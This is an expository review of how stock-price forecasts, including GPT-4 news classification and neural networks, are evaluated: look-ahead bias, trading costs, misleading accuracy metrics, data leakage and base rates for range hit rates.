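News can move a price before anyone can trade on it. Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, separate this first reaction from later price moves. In the October 2025 version, they asked GPT-4 to classify about 159,000 headlines as good for the share price, bad for it or uncertain. The headlines covered 4,123 American companies and were dated October 2021 to May 2024.

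Most headlines came out overnight. From the previous close to the next open, stocks with good news rose 1.27% on average and those with bad news fell 1.79%. A portfolio that bought the first group and sold the second would have gained on 93.3% of days. Nobody could have earned this gain, because it required trading at the previous close, before the news came out.

A trader who waited for the open could earn only the later drift. From the open to the close, the same portfolio gained 0.34% a day before costs, made money on 58% of days, and had an annualized Sharpe ratio of 2.97. Selling stocks with bad news contributed 0.26 percentage points of the daily gain. The drift continued for one more day, at 0.19%, and then disappeared.

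The fair benchmark is the latest price, as it was for Zhang's forecasts from the British market. Here that is the opening price, which already reflects most of the news.

The drift in the direction of GPT-4's answer also depended on the kind of news. It was −0.05%, indistinguishable from zero, after earnings reports, and 0.26% after reports of share dealing by a company's own managers. The drift was much stronger in small companies, and the largest third of companies showed none after bad news.

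The strategy's results worsened over time. The standard errors in the table are rough estimates, equal to one divided by the square root of the number of years.

| Period | Yearly Sharpe ratio before costs | Approximate standard error |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2021 | 6.54 | 2.0 |
| 2022 | 3.68 | 1.0 |
| 2023 | 2.33 | 1.0 |
| January–May 2024 | 1.22 | 1.5 |

The fall from the first period to the last is about twice its standard error, so it is probably real but hard to measure. Lopez-Lira and Tang think traders' growing use of language models may explain it, and they call the evidence suggestive. In i3 Invest's *Basic ChatGPT Strategy Vulnerable to Arbitrage*, Lopez-Lira says the basic strategy has probably already stopped working.

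### Hindsight in language models

A language model's training text can include accounts of the events that a researcher later uses it to forecast. If that text reports that an airline's shares collapsed in March 2020, the model may classify a February 2020 headline about the airline as bad news based on information that readers didn't have at the time. This leakage can occur even if the researcher gives the model only the headline.

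A model that has memorized a few past outcomes can show a large profit in a backtest. Suppose it has memorized what happened after 2% of headlines and guesses at random on the rest. It would get the direction right 51% of the time, which would not look suspicious. But the memorized moves are likely to be large, because dramatic events leave more text behind than dull ones. If those moves average 10%, the long and short sides of the portfolio each gain 0.2% a day, for a total of 0.4%, which is more than the whole drift after overnight news.

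*ChatGPT and Deepseek* (2025) forecasts monthly market returns from a language model's reading of the news. It argues that the bias should be limited because GPT-3.5 learned the general meaning of language, which is stable, and did not train on future returns. That argument is incomplete, because a model can learn how a company fared without training on its returns if thousands of articles describe what happened.

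It is safer to test a model only on news from after its training data ends, as Lopez-Lira and Tang did. The training data of their version of GPT-4 stops in September 2021. If some later text had slipped into that data, GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 might have been largest early in the sample. They checked for this and found that GPT-4 did better in the later part.

A later cutoff date does not remove every kind of hindsight. The version of GPT-4 tested dates from March 2023, so nobody could have used it in 2021 and 2022, when the strategy performed best. The gap is longer for StockGPT, whose test begins in 2001 but whose network design dates from 2017. These tests can show that prices contained a pattern, but a trader in 2001 did not have this kind of model to find it.

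### How trading costs consume a gross return

All the portfolios above replace most of their holdings every day. For a portfolio with $1 in long positions and $1 in short positions, replacing everything means trading $4 a day, because the trader closes $2 of old positions and opens $2 of new ones. Even a cost of 0.05% of the amount traded then reduces the return by 0.20% a day, or about 50% a year. Mai subtracts this cost to get from an annual return of 119% to 69%. The same deduction turns the 27% return of the portfolio weighted by market value into a loss of about 23%.

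The next table shows the cost per dollar traded that would wipe out each strategy's entire return. It assumes complete replacement of the StockGPT and CatBoost portfolios, and uses the reported turnover for the headline strategy. Costs are in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).

| Strategy | Gain per day with $1 on each side | Highest affordable cost per dollar traded |
|---|---|---|
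| StockGPT, equal amounts | 47 | 11.8 |
| StockGPT, weighted by market value | 11 | 2.7 |
| CatBoost, equal amounts | 37 | 9.3 |
| CatBoost, weighted by market value | 3 | 0.7 |
| GPT-4 on overnight headlines | 34 | 8.9 |

A single trade costs about half the bid-ask spread. By Lewellen's figures, that is about 8 basis points when companies are weighted by market value and around 50 when they are weighted equally. The studies leave out some of the smallest or cheapest stocks, so their average cost would be below 50 basis points, but the affordable costs in the table are still low. If a portfolio replaced only half its holdings each day, it could afford twice as much per trade.

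Rahimikia and colleagues applied costs more simply, as a daily charge on every position, including those the portfolio kept. A charge of 20 basis points adds up to 50.4% a year, which turns CatBoost's 47.0% annual return into a loss of 3.4%. The best TimesFM model's Sharpe ratio stayed just above zero, at 0.06. With charges of about 11 basis points for large companies and 21 for small ones, its ratio was 0.71 and CatBoost's was 0.16. At 40 basis points, all the models they compared lost money. Returns before costs also weakened towards the end of the period for every type of model.

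The main strategy trades in the opening and closing auctions, where everyone trades at the same price, so there is no spread. Its costs are commissions and price impact, the amount by which a trader's own orders move the price. Before costs, the strategy earned about 700% in total over the sample. A combined cost of 5 basis points for each purchase and sale cut this to just over 300%, 10 basis points cut it to just over 100%, and at 20 basis points the strategy lost money.

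Trading less helped only a little. When Lopez-Lira and Tang moved the portfolio a quarter of the way to its new target each day, turnover fell by about three quarters. At a cost of 10 basis points, the Sharpe ratio was 1.34, compared with 1.29 for full replacement.

*The Inefficient Pricing of News* describes its findings and those of a related study as showing a small but statistically significant profit after costs for sophisticated investors. That description seems fair for traders with very low costs, at least in the earlier years.

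### Predictions seconds ahead

Prices are much more predictable over a few seconds. In *How and When Are High-Frequency Stock Returns Predictable?* (2022), Aït-Sahalia, Fan and colleagues applied machine learning to records of individual trades and quotes. They found predictability "large, systematic, and pervasive" over short horizons, unlike over long horizons, where they say it is rare and inconsistent. The models correctly predicted the direction over the next five seconds 63% of the time, according to IR Impact's *Movement of lower-priced stocks easier to predict for HFT firms* (2022).

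Predictability over five seconds has almost no bearing on tomorrow's close. An American trading session lasts six and a half hours, or 4,680 periods of five seconds. If price changes are uncorrelated and equally volatile throughout the session, even a perfect forecast of the next five seconds would explain only 0.02% of the variance of the session's return.

The profit on each trade is tiny as well. For a $100 stock with a daily standard deviation of 1.5%, the average move in five seconds is about 1.8 cents. A trader who is right 63% of the time earns an average of 26% of that, or less than half a cent, if large and small moves are equally easy to predict. Buying at the ask and selling at the bid would cost 16 cents at the average spread of 0.16%. Such forecasts are more useful to market makers, who can adjust their quotes accordingly, or to someone timing an order they intend to place anyway.

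Predictability also depends partly on speed. Aït-Sahalia and colleagues estimated how much each millisecond of fresher data adds to predictability, and simulated a trader with imperfect information about incoming orders. A forecaster working from daily closing prices has neither advantage.

### A live competition over four weeks

The portfolios so far were all reconstructed from past data, but the M6 competition required teams to submit their forecasts before the outcomes were known. *The M6 forecasting competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2023) describes the results of 12 rounds between March 2022 and early 2023. Each round covered the next four weeks, so M6 provides little direct evidence about one-day forecasts.

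The teams forecast 50 American stocks and 50 exchange-traded funds. For each one, they gave the probability that its return would fall in the top fifth of the 100, the next fifth, and so on. The benchmark forecast gave every fifth a probability of 20%. The teams also chose a portfolio, and the benchmark portfolio put an equal amount in every asset.

Of the 163 teams that took part from the start, 38 beat the benchmark forecast and 47 beat the benchmark portfolio. Only 11 did both, and none of them improved on the benchmark forecast by more than 2.2%. These shares may understate what a committed team could do, since 39 teams never updated their first submission. All five winners of the forecasting prize updated theirs in every round.

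Three teams beat the benchmark forecast in all 12 rounds. If each round were a coin toss, one team would have a 1 in 4,096 chance of doing this, so some teams probably had real skill. That skill may have been in predicting volatility rather than direction. A volatile stock is more likely than a bond fund to finish in the top fifth, and also in the bottom fifth, so a team could beat the benchmark forecast by knowing only which assets were volatile.

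That may be one reason forecasting and investment scores were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.04. Makridakis and colleagues also found that even the 38 better forecasting teams were overconfident. When they gave an outcome a high probability, it happened less often than they had said.

Luck could account for the spread in investment results. Each team's score was its total return divided by the standard deviation of its daily returns. Over 240 trading days, a portfolio with an expected return of zero scores about zero on average, with a standard deviation of √240, or 15.5. The teams' scores varied less, with a standard deviation of 9.8. A few teams earned around 30% in a year when the benchmark portfolio gained 0.5%, but one year is too short to tell whether they could do it again.

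### Skill, risk, luck and selection

A profit after realistic costs, at prices a trader could have obtained, is good evidence that a forecast contained usable information, and more direct evidence than a small reduction in RMSE. It does not show where the profit came from.

Some of the return may be compensation for risk. Upadhyay's futures trades, for example, made money, but less than holding the contract would have. StockGPT's portfolio weighted by market value earned 27% a year before costs, but at its worst was down 76% from its peak. When Mai removed the part of the return that 11 common strategies, including short-term reversal, could explain, 17% was left. That remainder may still be compensation for a risk those strategies do not capture.

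Luck matters most in short tests. Over one year, a worthless strategy has an average Sharpe ratio of zero, with a standard error of about 1. The best of 100 independent worthless strategies would be expected to reach about 2.5 over one year, but only about 0.8 over ten. The headline strategy's Sharpe ratio of 2.97, over two years and eight months, is nearly five standard errors above zero, so luck alone is unlikely to explain the result before costs.

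Choosing the best result afterwards still exaggerates what a trader could have earned. In *Robustness and Exploitability of Intraday Stock Return Prediction*, LeCompte summarises a study by Fred Liu and Lars Stentoft that tested 17 methods at several short horizons over 142 months. The best stock portfolio had a Sharpe ratio of 3.79 after costs, which is too high for luck among 100 trials to explain. But many combinations of method and horizon lost money, and a trader would not have known in advance which combination to pick.

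Results from real funds avoid some of these problems, because the funds had to choose their methods in advance and pay their own trading costs. *Generative AI and Asset Management* finds that hedge funds that adopted generative AI earned abnormal returns 2 to 4 percentage points a year higher than those that did not. Other kinds of fund did not benefit. The study attributes the gain partly to the funds' AI staff, so the gain does not measure the effect of the models alone, or of one-day forecasts in particular. The gain is also far smaller than the yearly returns of 47% or 119% from the rankings before costs.

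## Accuracy figures that the last-price forecast also achieves

Studies of stock prices often report an R² of 0.99, a correlation above 0.99 or an average error below 1%. The last-price forecast can score just as well on all three, so these figures alone don't show that a forecast is more accurate than the last price.

### R² and correlation on price levels

When researchers calculate an ordinary R² on price levels, the benchmark is not the last price but the average price over the test period:

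R² = 1 − (average squared error) ÷ (variance of the price level).

For the last-price forecast, the average squared error is the average squared daily change. R² is 1 minus this error divided by the variance of the price over the test period. Over several years a price varies far more than it does in a day, so the fraction is close to zero and R² is close to 1.

For a random walk, the fraction depends only on the length of the test. Let σ² be the variance of a daily change. Two prices k days apart differ by k changes, so their squared difference averages kσ². Two days picked at random from a test of n days are on average about n/3 days apart, and a variance is half the average squared difference between two randomly picked values. The price level therefore has a variance of about nσ²/6, and

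R² ≈ 1 − 6/n.

The last-price forecast scores about 0.976 over 250 days and 0.994 over 1,000, even though nobody can predict the changes.

Sitaula and Opitz (2026), in *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM*, forecast the next day's close of the S&P 500 on 966 days from September 2021 to July 2025. The last-price forecast had a correlation of 0.9973 with the actual close. Squaring the correlation gives an R² of about 0.9946, while the R² formula gives 0.9938. They compared the last-price forecast with five linear regressions and 24 neural network designs, and trained each network 30 times from different random starting points. No model had a lower average RMSE than the last-price forecast. The table shows some of the better models, with the R² against the last price calculated from the RMSEs.

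| Forecast | RMSE, index points | Average error | Correlation with actual close | R² against the last price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last price | 53.16 | 0.817% | 0.9973 | 0 |
| Three-layer recurrent network | 53.97 | 0.837% | 0.9972 | −3.1% |
| LSTM network, 30 units | 54.06 | 0.843% | 0.9972 | −3.4% |
| Lasso regression | 54.63 | 0.864% | 0.9971 | −5.6% |
| Single-layer recurrent network, 50 units | 56.27 | 0.881% | 0.9970 | −12.0% |

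The squared error rises by 12% from the first row to the last, while the correlation falls by only 0.0003. Averaging ten three-layer networks lowered the RMSE to 53.71. The difference from the last-price forecast was then not significant (p = 0.25), so the data don't show that the best networks are reliably worse either.

Real forecasting skill also barely changes an R² on price levels. A model with a daily R² of 0.4% against the last price would be valuable to a trader, but it would raise the level R² in this test only from 0.9946 to 0.99462. A price five days old would still score about 0.973 if daily changes are uncorrelated. Correlation has the further weakness that adding 500 points to every forecast does not change it.

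*A decomposition-integration framework coupling singular spectrum analysis with a volatility-adaptive LSTM* (2026) cites a model by Mutinda and Yong with an R² above 0.994 on six stock indexes. Forecasting each day's price as the last price gives about the same R² on a 1,000-day random walk. Without the last-price forecast's R² on the same days as the model's, the model's R² is not evidence of skill.

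### Charts in which the forecast trails the price

Charts of forecast and actual prices mislead for the same reason. The line of last-price forecasts is the line of actual closes moved one day to the right, so on a chart covering several years the two seem to coincide. Hewamalage and colleagues explain that the eye follows the horizontal distance between the lines, while the forecast error is the vertical distance. For the first section's invented stock, the vertical distance on Thursday was $2.00.

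In *Stock price forecasting with Deep Learning*, Moudiki drew such charts for four European indexes and three American shares using only the last price, and described the result as "just perfect". Hewamalage and colleagues suggest plotting forecasts against actual values instead, to remove the time axis. But Moudiki's plot of that kind looks just as good, because differences in the price level still dominate it. Plotting the forecast change against the actual change is more informative, because every point for the last-price forecast then has a forecast change of zero.

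A trailing line doesn't prove that a model is useless, because good forecasts also stay close to the last price.

### Average percentage errors

The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) divides each miss by the actual price and averages the results. For the last-price forecast, it is almost exactly the average size of the daily move. On the S&P 500 it was 0.817%, which someone could present as 99.2% accuracy.

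Suppose a study of a stock index reports an average error of 0.63% for a neural network and much larger errors for a random walk. The last-price forecast's average error is the index's average absolute daily move, which is about 80% of the daily standard deviation if returns are normally distributed. The last-price forecast would therefore also have an average error of 0.63% on an index with a daily standard deviation of 0.79%. An index that volatile is not unusual, and would be somewhat less volatile than the S&P 500 was in Sitaula and Opitz's test. The network's error is evidence of skill only if the index moved by clearly more than 0.63% on an average day of the test.

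The random walk's errors are so large that the study probably did not update it every day. A random-walk forecast made once, at the start of the test, is a flat line, and its typical error grows with the square root of the number of days since then. Averaged over n days, the error is about ⅔√n times the one-day error, so a one-day error of 0.63% becomes an average error of about 6.6% over 250 days. A network that receives each new closing price will easily beat this fixed forecast.

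### Explaining the close with the same day's prices

Some models score higher than the last price could because they use other prices from the same day they predict. In *Effectiveness of Open, High and Low Prices in Stock Market Price Prediction*, Ngwakwe (2024) fitted a regression to 43 days of prices from May to July 2024, using each day's open, high and low to explain that day's market price, apparently the close. The R² was 0.975 for the S&P 500 and 0.989 for the Shanghai Composite. By the formula above, the last price would score only about 0.86 on a random walk of that length.

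Nobody knows a day's high and low for certain until the session ends, when the close is also known. The close always lies between them, so anyone who knew both in advance could forecast their midpoint and never miss the close by more than half the daily range.

Ngwakwe also reads the regression coefficients as "prediction rates", so the S&P 500 low, with a coefficient of 0.714, has a rate of 71%, and the open, with a coefficient of −0.421, has a rate of 42%. But a coefficient is the change in the fitted price when one input rises by a point and the others stay the same, not a share of correct forecasts. The open's coefficient is negative because a price that opens near the day's low and climbs will close near the high. In another regression, on S&P 500 data from 2020–2021, the high had a coefficient of 1.12, which by that reading would be a success rate of 112%.

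Ngwakwe presents that regression and three others, covering the pandemic and the 2008–2009 financial crisis, as verification. But each was fitted separately to its own period, so none tests forecasts on days outside the data used to fit it.

### Leakage while preparing the data

Using a day's high and low to forecast its close is an obvious form of leakage. Leakage during data preparation is harder to spot. Hewamalage and colleagues warn against scaling, smoothing or decomposing a whole series before splitting it into training and test data.

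Scaling often sets the lowest price to 0 and the highest to 1. If a researcher scales the whole series and the training data end at a high of 0.55, the scaled values show that the price later rises much further. This probably helps a one-day forecast only slightly, because knowing the future maximum is little help in predicting the price on any particular day.

Smoothing and decomposition can reveal much more. Decomposition splits a series into slow and fast waves, and smoothing removes the fast ones. When a method processes the whole series at once, each day's value may depend on later prices. The simplest example is a centred three-day average, which for the invented stock's Wednesday is

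(101.00 + 100.50 + 102.50) ÷ 3 = 101.33.

A model that receives this average on Wednesday evening, together with Tuesday's and Wednesday's closes, can calculate Thursday's close exactly. Multiplying the unrounded average by three and subtracting the other two closes gives $102.50. Real decomposition methods are more complicated, but a flexible model may learn to extract some of the same information.

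*Engineering Carbon Credits Towards A Responsible FinTech Era* (2025), a review that covers carbon price forecasts, calls this decomposition leakage and finds that studies don't always discuss it. The remedy is to decompose each input window separately, using only data up to the day of the forecast. *VMDNet* (2025) does this for electricity demand. *Deep Learning-Based Financial Time Series Forecasting* (2025) does it for financial series, using a 32-trading-day window that moves forward one day at a time. Decomposing every window separately takes more computing time, which may be one reason researchers skip it.

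Smoothing also distorts the results if researchers score forecasts against smoothed prices. Suppose the target is the centred three-day average instead of the next close. If daily changes are uncorrelated, the last price misses this target by two thirds of the next day's change plus one third of the following day's. Its RMSE is then √5/3, or about 75%, of its RMSE against the next close, which would reduce the S&P 500 figure from 53 points to about 40. Repeating the latest smoothed value, which already includes the next day's close, would reduce it to about 31. Sitaula and Opitz estimate that smoothed targets, combined with reporting only the best training run, can turn an RMSE of about 55 points into one of about 34. By the calculation above, a forecast with no skill could score as well on such a target.

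Reporting only the best run can mislead, even with the right target. The best of Sitaula and Opitz's 180 runs with single-layer recurrent networks had an RMSE of 52.99, slightly lower than that of the last-price forecast, but each of the six designs had an average RMSE above 56.

Mismatched dates are another source of leakage. If two columns of a table are misaligned by a day, a model may receive the closing price it is supposed to forecast. Economic statistics cause a subtler problem. The American unemployment rate for March, for example, comes out in early April, but databases usually date it March. Sitaula and Opitz used each monthly figure throughout the month it describes, so their models may have received some figures weeks early. If so, the early figures did not help the models enough to beat the last price.

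A researcher can catch many of these mistakes by running the whole procedure, from preparing the data to scoring, on simulated random walks. No method can beat the last price on a random walk except by luck, so a consistent gain suggests leakage. This check won't reveal errors in the dates of outside data.

### Counting correct directions

Counting how often a forecast gets the direction right avoids the problem with price levels, but the base rate is not always 50%. If a stock rises on 54% of days, someone who says "up" every day is right 54% of the time.

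The economists Hashem Pesaran and Allan Timmermann published a test in 1992 that allows for this. Let p be the share of days on which the price rises and q the share on which the model forecasts a rise. If forecasts and outcomes are unrelated, the expected hit rate is

H* = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

In a large sample of n days, the test statistic for an actual hit rate of H is approximately

PT = (H − H*) ÷ √[4p(1 − p)q(1 − q) ÷ n].

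Suppose a stock rises on 54% of 1,000 days, and a model that forecasts a rise on 90% of them is right 54% of the time. Its hit rate, H, is 2.5 standard errors above the 50% expected from coin tosses. But H*, the hit rate expected if the forecasts were independent of the outcomes, is 53.2%. The model beats that by only 0.8 percentage points, and the Pesaran-Timmermann statistic (PT) is about 0.8. If a model always forecasts a rise, H equals H* and the denominator of PT is zero, so the test cannot be calculated.

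The last-price forecast predicts no direction, but Moudiki calculated hit rates for it by comparing the change between successive forecasts with the change in price. This is the same as predicting that yesterday's direction will repeat, which was right on 44% to 49% of days. Days without a change counted as misses, which may partly explain why the rates were below 50%.

Peter Christoffersen and Francis Diebold showed in 2006 that predictable volatility makes the direction of returns predictable even when the expected return is constant, as long as it is not zero. If returns are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the probability of a rise is Φ(μ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With an average daily return of 0.04%, the probability of a rise is 53.2% when the standard deviation is 0.5%, and 50.8% when it is 2%. Over 21 days, the probabilities are about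 64% and 54%, so the effect is easier to see in monthly returns.

The probability of a rise stays above 50% in both cases, so predicting "up" every day is still right most often. Suppose calm and turbulent days are equally common, and a model predicts "up" on calm days and "down" on turbulent ones. It is right 51.2% of the time, compared with 52.0% for always predicting "up". But H* is 50%, so the expected PT statistic reaches 2 with about 7,000 days of data. A model can therefore detect a real pattern and still be less accurate than a fixed rule.

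### When the opening price is already known

Chen (2026), in *A Statistical-Finance Benchmark for Same-Day Directional Stock Prediction*, reports much higher hit rates for the S&P 500 fund SPY. The models forecast whether a day's close will be above the previous close, using the opening and closing prices of the two previous days and that day's opening price. Over the 800 trading days ending in March 2024, a logistic regression was right 71.09% of the time. A random forest and XGBoost, which both combine many decision trees, were right 61.20% and 58.45% of the time, and always forecasting a rise was right 52.57% of the time.

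By the time a forecaster knows the open, part of the day's change has already happened. If SPY closed at $500 and opens at $504, it has to fall by more than $4 during the session to finish the day lower. The share of the variance of close-to-close returns that arises between the close and the next open is the overnight share, w. Suppose overnight and intraday returns are independent and normal, with an average of zero. The correlation between the overnight return and the full day's return is then √w, and the probability that they have the same sign is

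½ + arcsin(√w)/π.

On a random walk, a forecaster who predicts that the price will end the day on the same side of the previous close as it opened is right 60% of the time at w = 0.1, 65% at 0.2, 68% at 0.3 and 75% at 0.5.

A hit rate of 71.09% corresponds to a w of about 0.38, although with sampling error over 800 days, any value from about 0.29 to 0.48 would fit. *They Chose to Not Tell You* (Knuteson, 2021) shows that SPY's overnight returns were less spread out than its intraday returns from 1993 to June 2021, which suggests a w below one half. That is consistent with 0.38, though the two periods hardly overlap. The logistic regression could easily have learned the rule, because it classifies days by a weighted sum of its inputs, and opposite weights on the open and the previous close give the overnight change.

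Chen concludes that these inputs contain detectable information about same-day direction, and stresses that the forecasts are not equivalent to ones made before the session. This is correct, but the study does not compare the models with the sign of the overnight change, so it doesn't show that they can forecast the rest of the session. The published figures imply that XGBoost forecast a rise on about 35% of days, which gives an H* of 49.2% and a Pesaran–Timmermann statistic of about 5.5. That is too high to be luck, but it doesn't show that the model can forecast the rest of the session either, because a forecast that only repeated the sign of the overnight change would also pass the test.

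XGBoost's hit rate rose to 72.7% on the 154 days when it predicted a move of at least 1%. A higher hit rate on large predicted moves also doesn't require skill. If the daily standard deviation is 1% and w is 0.38, a day that opens 1% above the previous close will end above it about 90% of the time, even if prices follow a random walk.

The tree models may have done worse than the logistic regression because they forecast the price itself. A decision tree forecasts an average of past prices, so it has trouble when the market reaches new highs, which would explain why XGBoost forecast so few rises. Hewamalage and colleagues describe the same weakness in machine-learning models that have not been adapted to rising series.

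The price forecasts' errors are also unimpressive. The random forest had a MAPE of 0.785% and XGBoost had 0.882%. In Sitaula and Opitz's test on the S&P 500, using the previous close as the forecast gave a MAPE of 0.817%. With a w of 0.38, using the open instead would reduce that error to about 0.64%. The comparison is rough because the two test periods only partly overlap.

Chen's random forest was right even more often, 69.46% of the time, about whether the day's high would exceed the previous day's high. Some of these forecasts are certain to be right, because a stock that opens above the previous day's high has already exceeded it.

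A fairer test would be to predict whether the close will be above the open. If prices follow a random walk, the overnight change doesn't help with this prediction, so the hit rate would measure only how well the models predict the price move after the open.

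## Counting forecasts that fall inside the next day's price range

For the invented stock in the first section, the last-price forecast fell inside the day's price range on Tuesday and Wednesday. On Thursday the forecast was $100.50, below the day's low of $100.90. The range hit rate is the share of days when the forecast falls inside the range, so here it is two out of three, or 67%.

If a forecaster issued 80% intervals and only 67% of outcomes fell inside them over many days, the intervals would have failed. A range hit rate has no such target, because the daily range is part of the outcome and its width depends on how much the price moved that day. The hit rate can only be compared with a base rate.

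A hit is also a poor measure of how close the forecast came to the closing price. Tuesday's last-price forecast counts as a hit although it missed the close by $1.00. A rule that adds 50 cents to the last price every day gave forecasts inside the range on Tuesday and Thursday, so it has the same 67% hit rate as the last-price forecast, even though its squared errors over the three days were a third lower.

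### The base rate of the last-price forecast

The base rate is easiest to calculate for a random walk. Suppose the overnight change is normally distributed with mean zero, and the price then moves continuously through the session with constant volatility and no drift. The last price falls inside the next day's range if the price touches it between the open and the close.

Suppose a stock closed at $100 and opens at $101. A forecast of $100 is a hit only if the price falls to $100 during the session. From there, the price is as likely to end the day above $100 as below, so half of the paths that touch $100 end below it. Every path that ends below $100 must also have touched it, so the probability of touching $100 is twice the probability of closing below it. Mathematicians call this the reflection principle, because each path that touches the level has an equally likely mirror image from that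 moment on.

The same argument applies when the stock opens lower, so the base rate is twice the probability that the open and the close lie on opposite sides of the last price. The previous section gave the probability that they lie on the same side as ½ + arcsin(√w)/π, where w is the overnight share. The probability of opposite sides is ½ − arcsin(√w)/π, and doubling it gives

base rate = 1 − (2/π) arcsin(√w).

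The table also shows the base rate for a forecast that repeats the previous day's opening price. That price is a full day older than the new open, so the formula becomes 1 − (2/π) arctan(1/√(1 − w)).

| Overnight share, w | Hit rate of the previous close | Hit rate of the previous open |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 86% | 49% |
| 0.10 | 80% | 48% |
| 0.20 | 70% | 46% |
| 0.25 | 67% | 45% |
| 0.30 | 63% | 44% |
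| 0.40 | 56% | 42% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 39% |

Neither formula includes volatility. If a stock becomes three times as volatile, the last-price forecast's typical error and the typical range both triple, so the hit rate stays the same.

The formula also shows how much a range hit rate can differ from coverage. With an overnight share of 0.2, the average daily range is about 1.4 daily standard deviations wide. An interval of that width, issued in advance and centred on the last price, would contain the close on about 52% of days, compared with a range hit rate of 70%.

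### Measured overnight shares

Opening and closing prices are enough to estimate w, but intraday data measure the whole day's variance more precisely. Hansen and Lunde (2005), in *A Realized Variance for the Whole Day Based on Intermittent High-Frequency Data*, work out the best way to combine the squared overnight return with the variance measured during the session.

Published estimates of how much prices move while exchanges are closed differ widely. French and Roll (1986), in *Stock Return Variances*, studied all common stocks on the New York and American exchanges from 1963 to 1982. If prices had moved as much per hour when the exchanges were closed as when they were open, the variance from Friday's close to Monday's would have been three times that of an ordinary weekday. It was only 10.7% higher. From such comparisons, they calculated that hourly variance was 13 to 100 times larger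 during trading than when the exchanges were closed, depending on the type of closure.

A weekday has six trading hours and 18 other hours, so an hourly ratio of R gives an overnight share of w = 18/(18 + 6R). That share was therefore between 3% and 19%, and the base rate was between 72% and 89%. For simplicity, this calculation treats volatility as constant within trading hours and within non-trading hours.

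Newer estimates of the overnight share are higher. Zhang and Zhao (2020), in *Is Overnight Volatility Overlooked?*, used futures that trade almost around the clock and found that more than 40% of the daily volatility of the S&P 500 and Nasdaq-100 arises overnight. If that is a share of variance, the base rate is at most about 56%. If it is a share of the sum of the overnight and session standard deviations, w is at least 0.31 and the base rate is at most 63%. A blog post, Falkenblog's *another overnight return puzzle* (2012), attributes about two thirds of the risk of stocks to the trading session. That would leave about a third for the night and give a base rate of about 61%.

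Chen's results for same-day direction, in the previous section, are consistent with this. If the logistic regression only repeated the sign of the overnight change, its 71% hit rate implies a base rate of 2 × (1 − 0.71), or about 58%, for SPY in the years up to March 2024.

The overnight share may have risen since the 1960s, but these studies use different assets and methods, so they are weak evidence of a trend.

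Assets differ in how much of their volatility occurs overnight. *Asynchronous ADRs* (2016) reports that SPY was much more volatile during the session than overnight from 2004 to 2014, unlike US-traded securities tied to foreign markets. Their home markets trade while New York is closed, so much of their news arrives overnight. With an overnight share of 0.7, the base rate would be only 37%. A forecast with a 50% hit rate could therefore beat the last price for a foreign share but do much worse than the last price for a domestic one.

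### How often the price returns to the previous close

A gap is the difference between the previous close and the open, and traders say it "fills" if the price returns to the previous close during the session. A filled gap is a hit for the last-price forecast, so counts of filled gaps measure the base rate directly.

The counts below are about two decades old and come from trading websites, not journals. The sources are MyPivots' *Fading the Gap* and TraderFeed's *Do Opening Gaps Tend to Fill?* (2006) and *Opening Price Gaps and Reversions to Average Trading Prices* (2007). The last column gives the overnight share at which the formula would produce the same hit rate.

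| Source | Data | Days that returned to the previous close | Share | Implied w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MyPivots | S&P 500 futures, January 2002 to February 2004 | 402 of 528 | 76% | 0.13 |
| TraderFeed | SPY, May 2003 to November 2006 | 667 of 897 | 74% | 0.15 |
| TraderFeed | SPY, 2004 to October 2007 | 696 of 962 | 72% | 0.18 |

The two SPY samples overlap by almost three years, so they are not independent. Each sample's subgroups add up to its full number of days, so neither count leaves any out. MyPivots counts 14 days without a gap as filled. That is correct for a range hit rate, because the last price equals the open on those days, and the open is always inside the day's range. Without those days, the count is 388 of 514, or 75%.

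The hit rate in 2007 also depended on the size of the gap. SPY opened within 0.10% of the previous close on 28% of days and more than 0.35% away on 22%. These shares fit a normal distribution with a standard deviation of about 0.28%. If w is 0.18, the session's standard deviation is about 0.60%, and a random walk would return to the previous close on about 93% of days with the smallest gaps and 43% of days with the largest. SPY did so on 93% and 46%.

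TraderFeed explains the pattern differently, saying that a large gap means traders are repricing stocks because of news, while after a small gap the price tends to drift back. The random walk produces nearly the same numbers without any tendency to drift back, because the price is more likely to reach a nearby level than a distant one.

A high fill rate doesn't make it profitable to bet that gaps will fill, either. A trader who bets at the open that the price will return to the previous close gains the size of the gap when it does. On a random walk the expected profit is zero, so if the bet wins 76% of the time, the average loss must be about three times the average gain. In MyPivots' test, the bet earned an average of 0.57 index points a day after commissions. Daily results ranged from a loss of 24.5 points to a gain of 23.5, so the average could plausibly be due to luck.

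In the futures data, the price returned to the previous close on 65% of Mondays and 79% of other days, possibly because more news can build up over a weekend than over one night. Leaving out Mondays would raise the base rate.

### How real prices differ from the formula

The formula treats overnight and session returns as uncorrelated, which is nearly true. *The fine structure of volatility feedback II* (Blanc, Chicheportiche and Bouchaud, 2013) reports a correlation of −0.021 between the overnight return and the following session's return for 280 large American stocks from 2000 to 2009. *Statistical analysis of the overnight and daytime return* (2009), which covers all stocks on the New York exchange, also finds a weak negative correlation. A correlation of −0.021 means prices move back very slightly after a gap, which raises the base rate by about half a percentage point.

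The assumption that overnight changes are normally distributed is less accurate. Blanc and colleagues found that, even after allowing for changing volatility, extreme surprises are far more common in overnight returns than in session returns. Many companies publish their news when the market is closed, so prices move little on most nights and sharply on a few.

Fat tails can raise the base rate even if the overnight share stays the same. Suppose nine nights in ten have a variance equal to 10% of the average full day's, and the tenth has a variance of 110%, so the overnight share is still 0.2. The last price is inside the range on 78% of days after quiet nights and 45% after volatile ones, for an average of 75% instead of 70%.

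That calculation assumes that sessions are equally volatile after quiet and volatile nights. According to *Asymmetry of cross correlations between intra-day and overnight volatilities* (2015), a volatile night tends to precede a volatile session, so a wider range partly offsets a larger gap. If both volatilities always rose in the same proportion, the base rate would return to 70%. The true effect of fat tails probably lies between these cases, so the overnight shares in the last table may be somewhat too low.

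Trading in separate steps lowers the base rate, because the price can jump over the last price or turn back just before a trade happens there. A standard approximation treats the last price as farther away by 0.58 times the standard deviation of one step. This lowers a base rate of 70% by about two percentage points for a stock that trades once a minute, and by about 13 points for one that trades ten times a day. Rounding to whole cents raises the base rate, because it allows a stock to open at exactly the previous close.

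Because of these effects, the formula is only a rough guide. For an actual test, the researcher can count how often the previous close fell inside the range on the same days.
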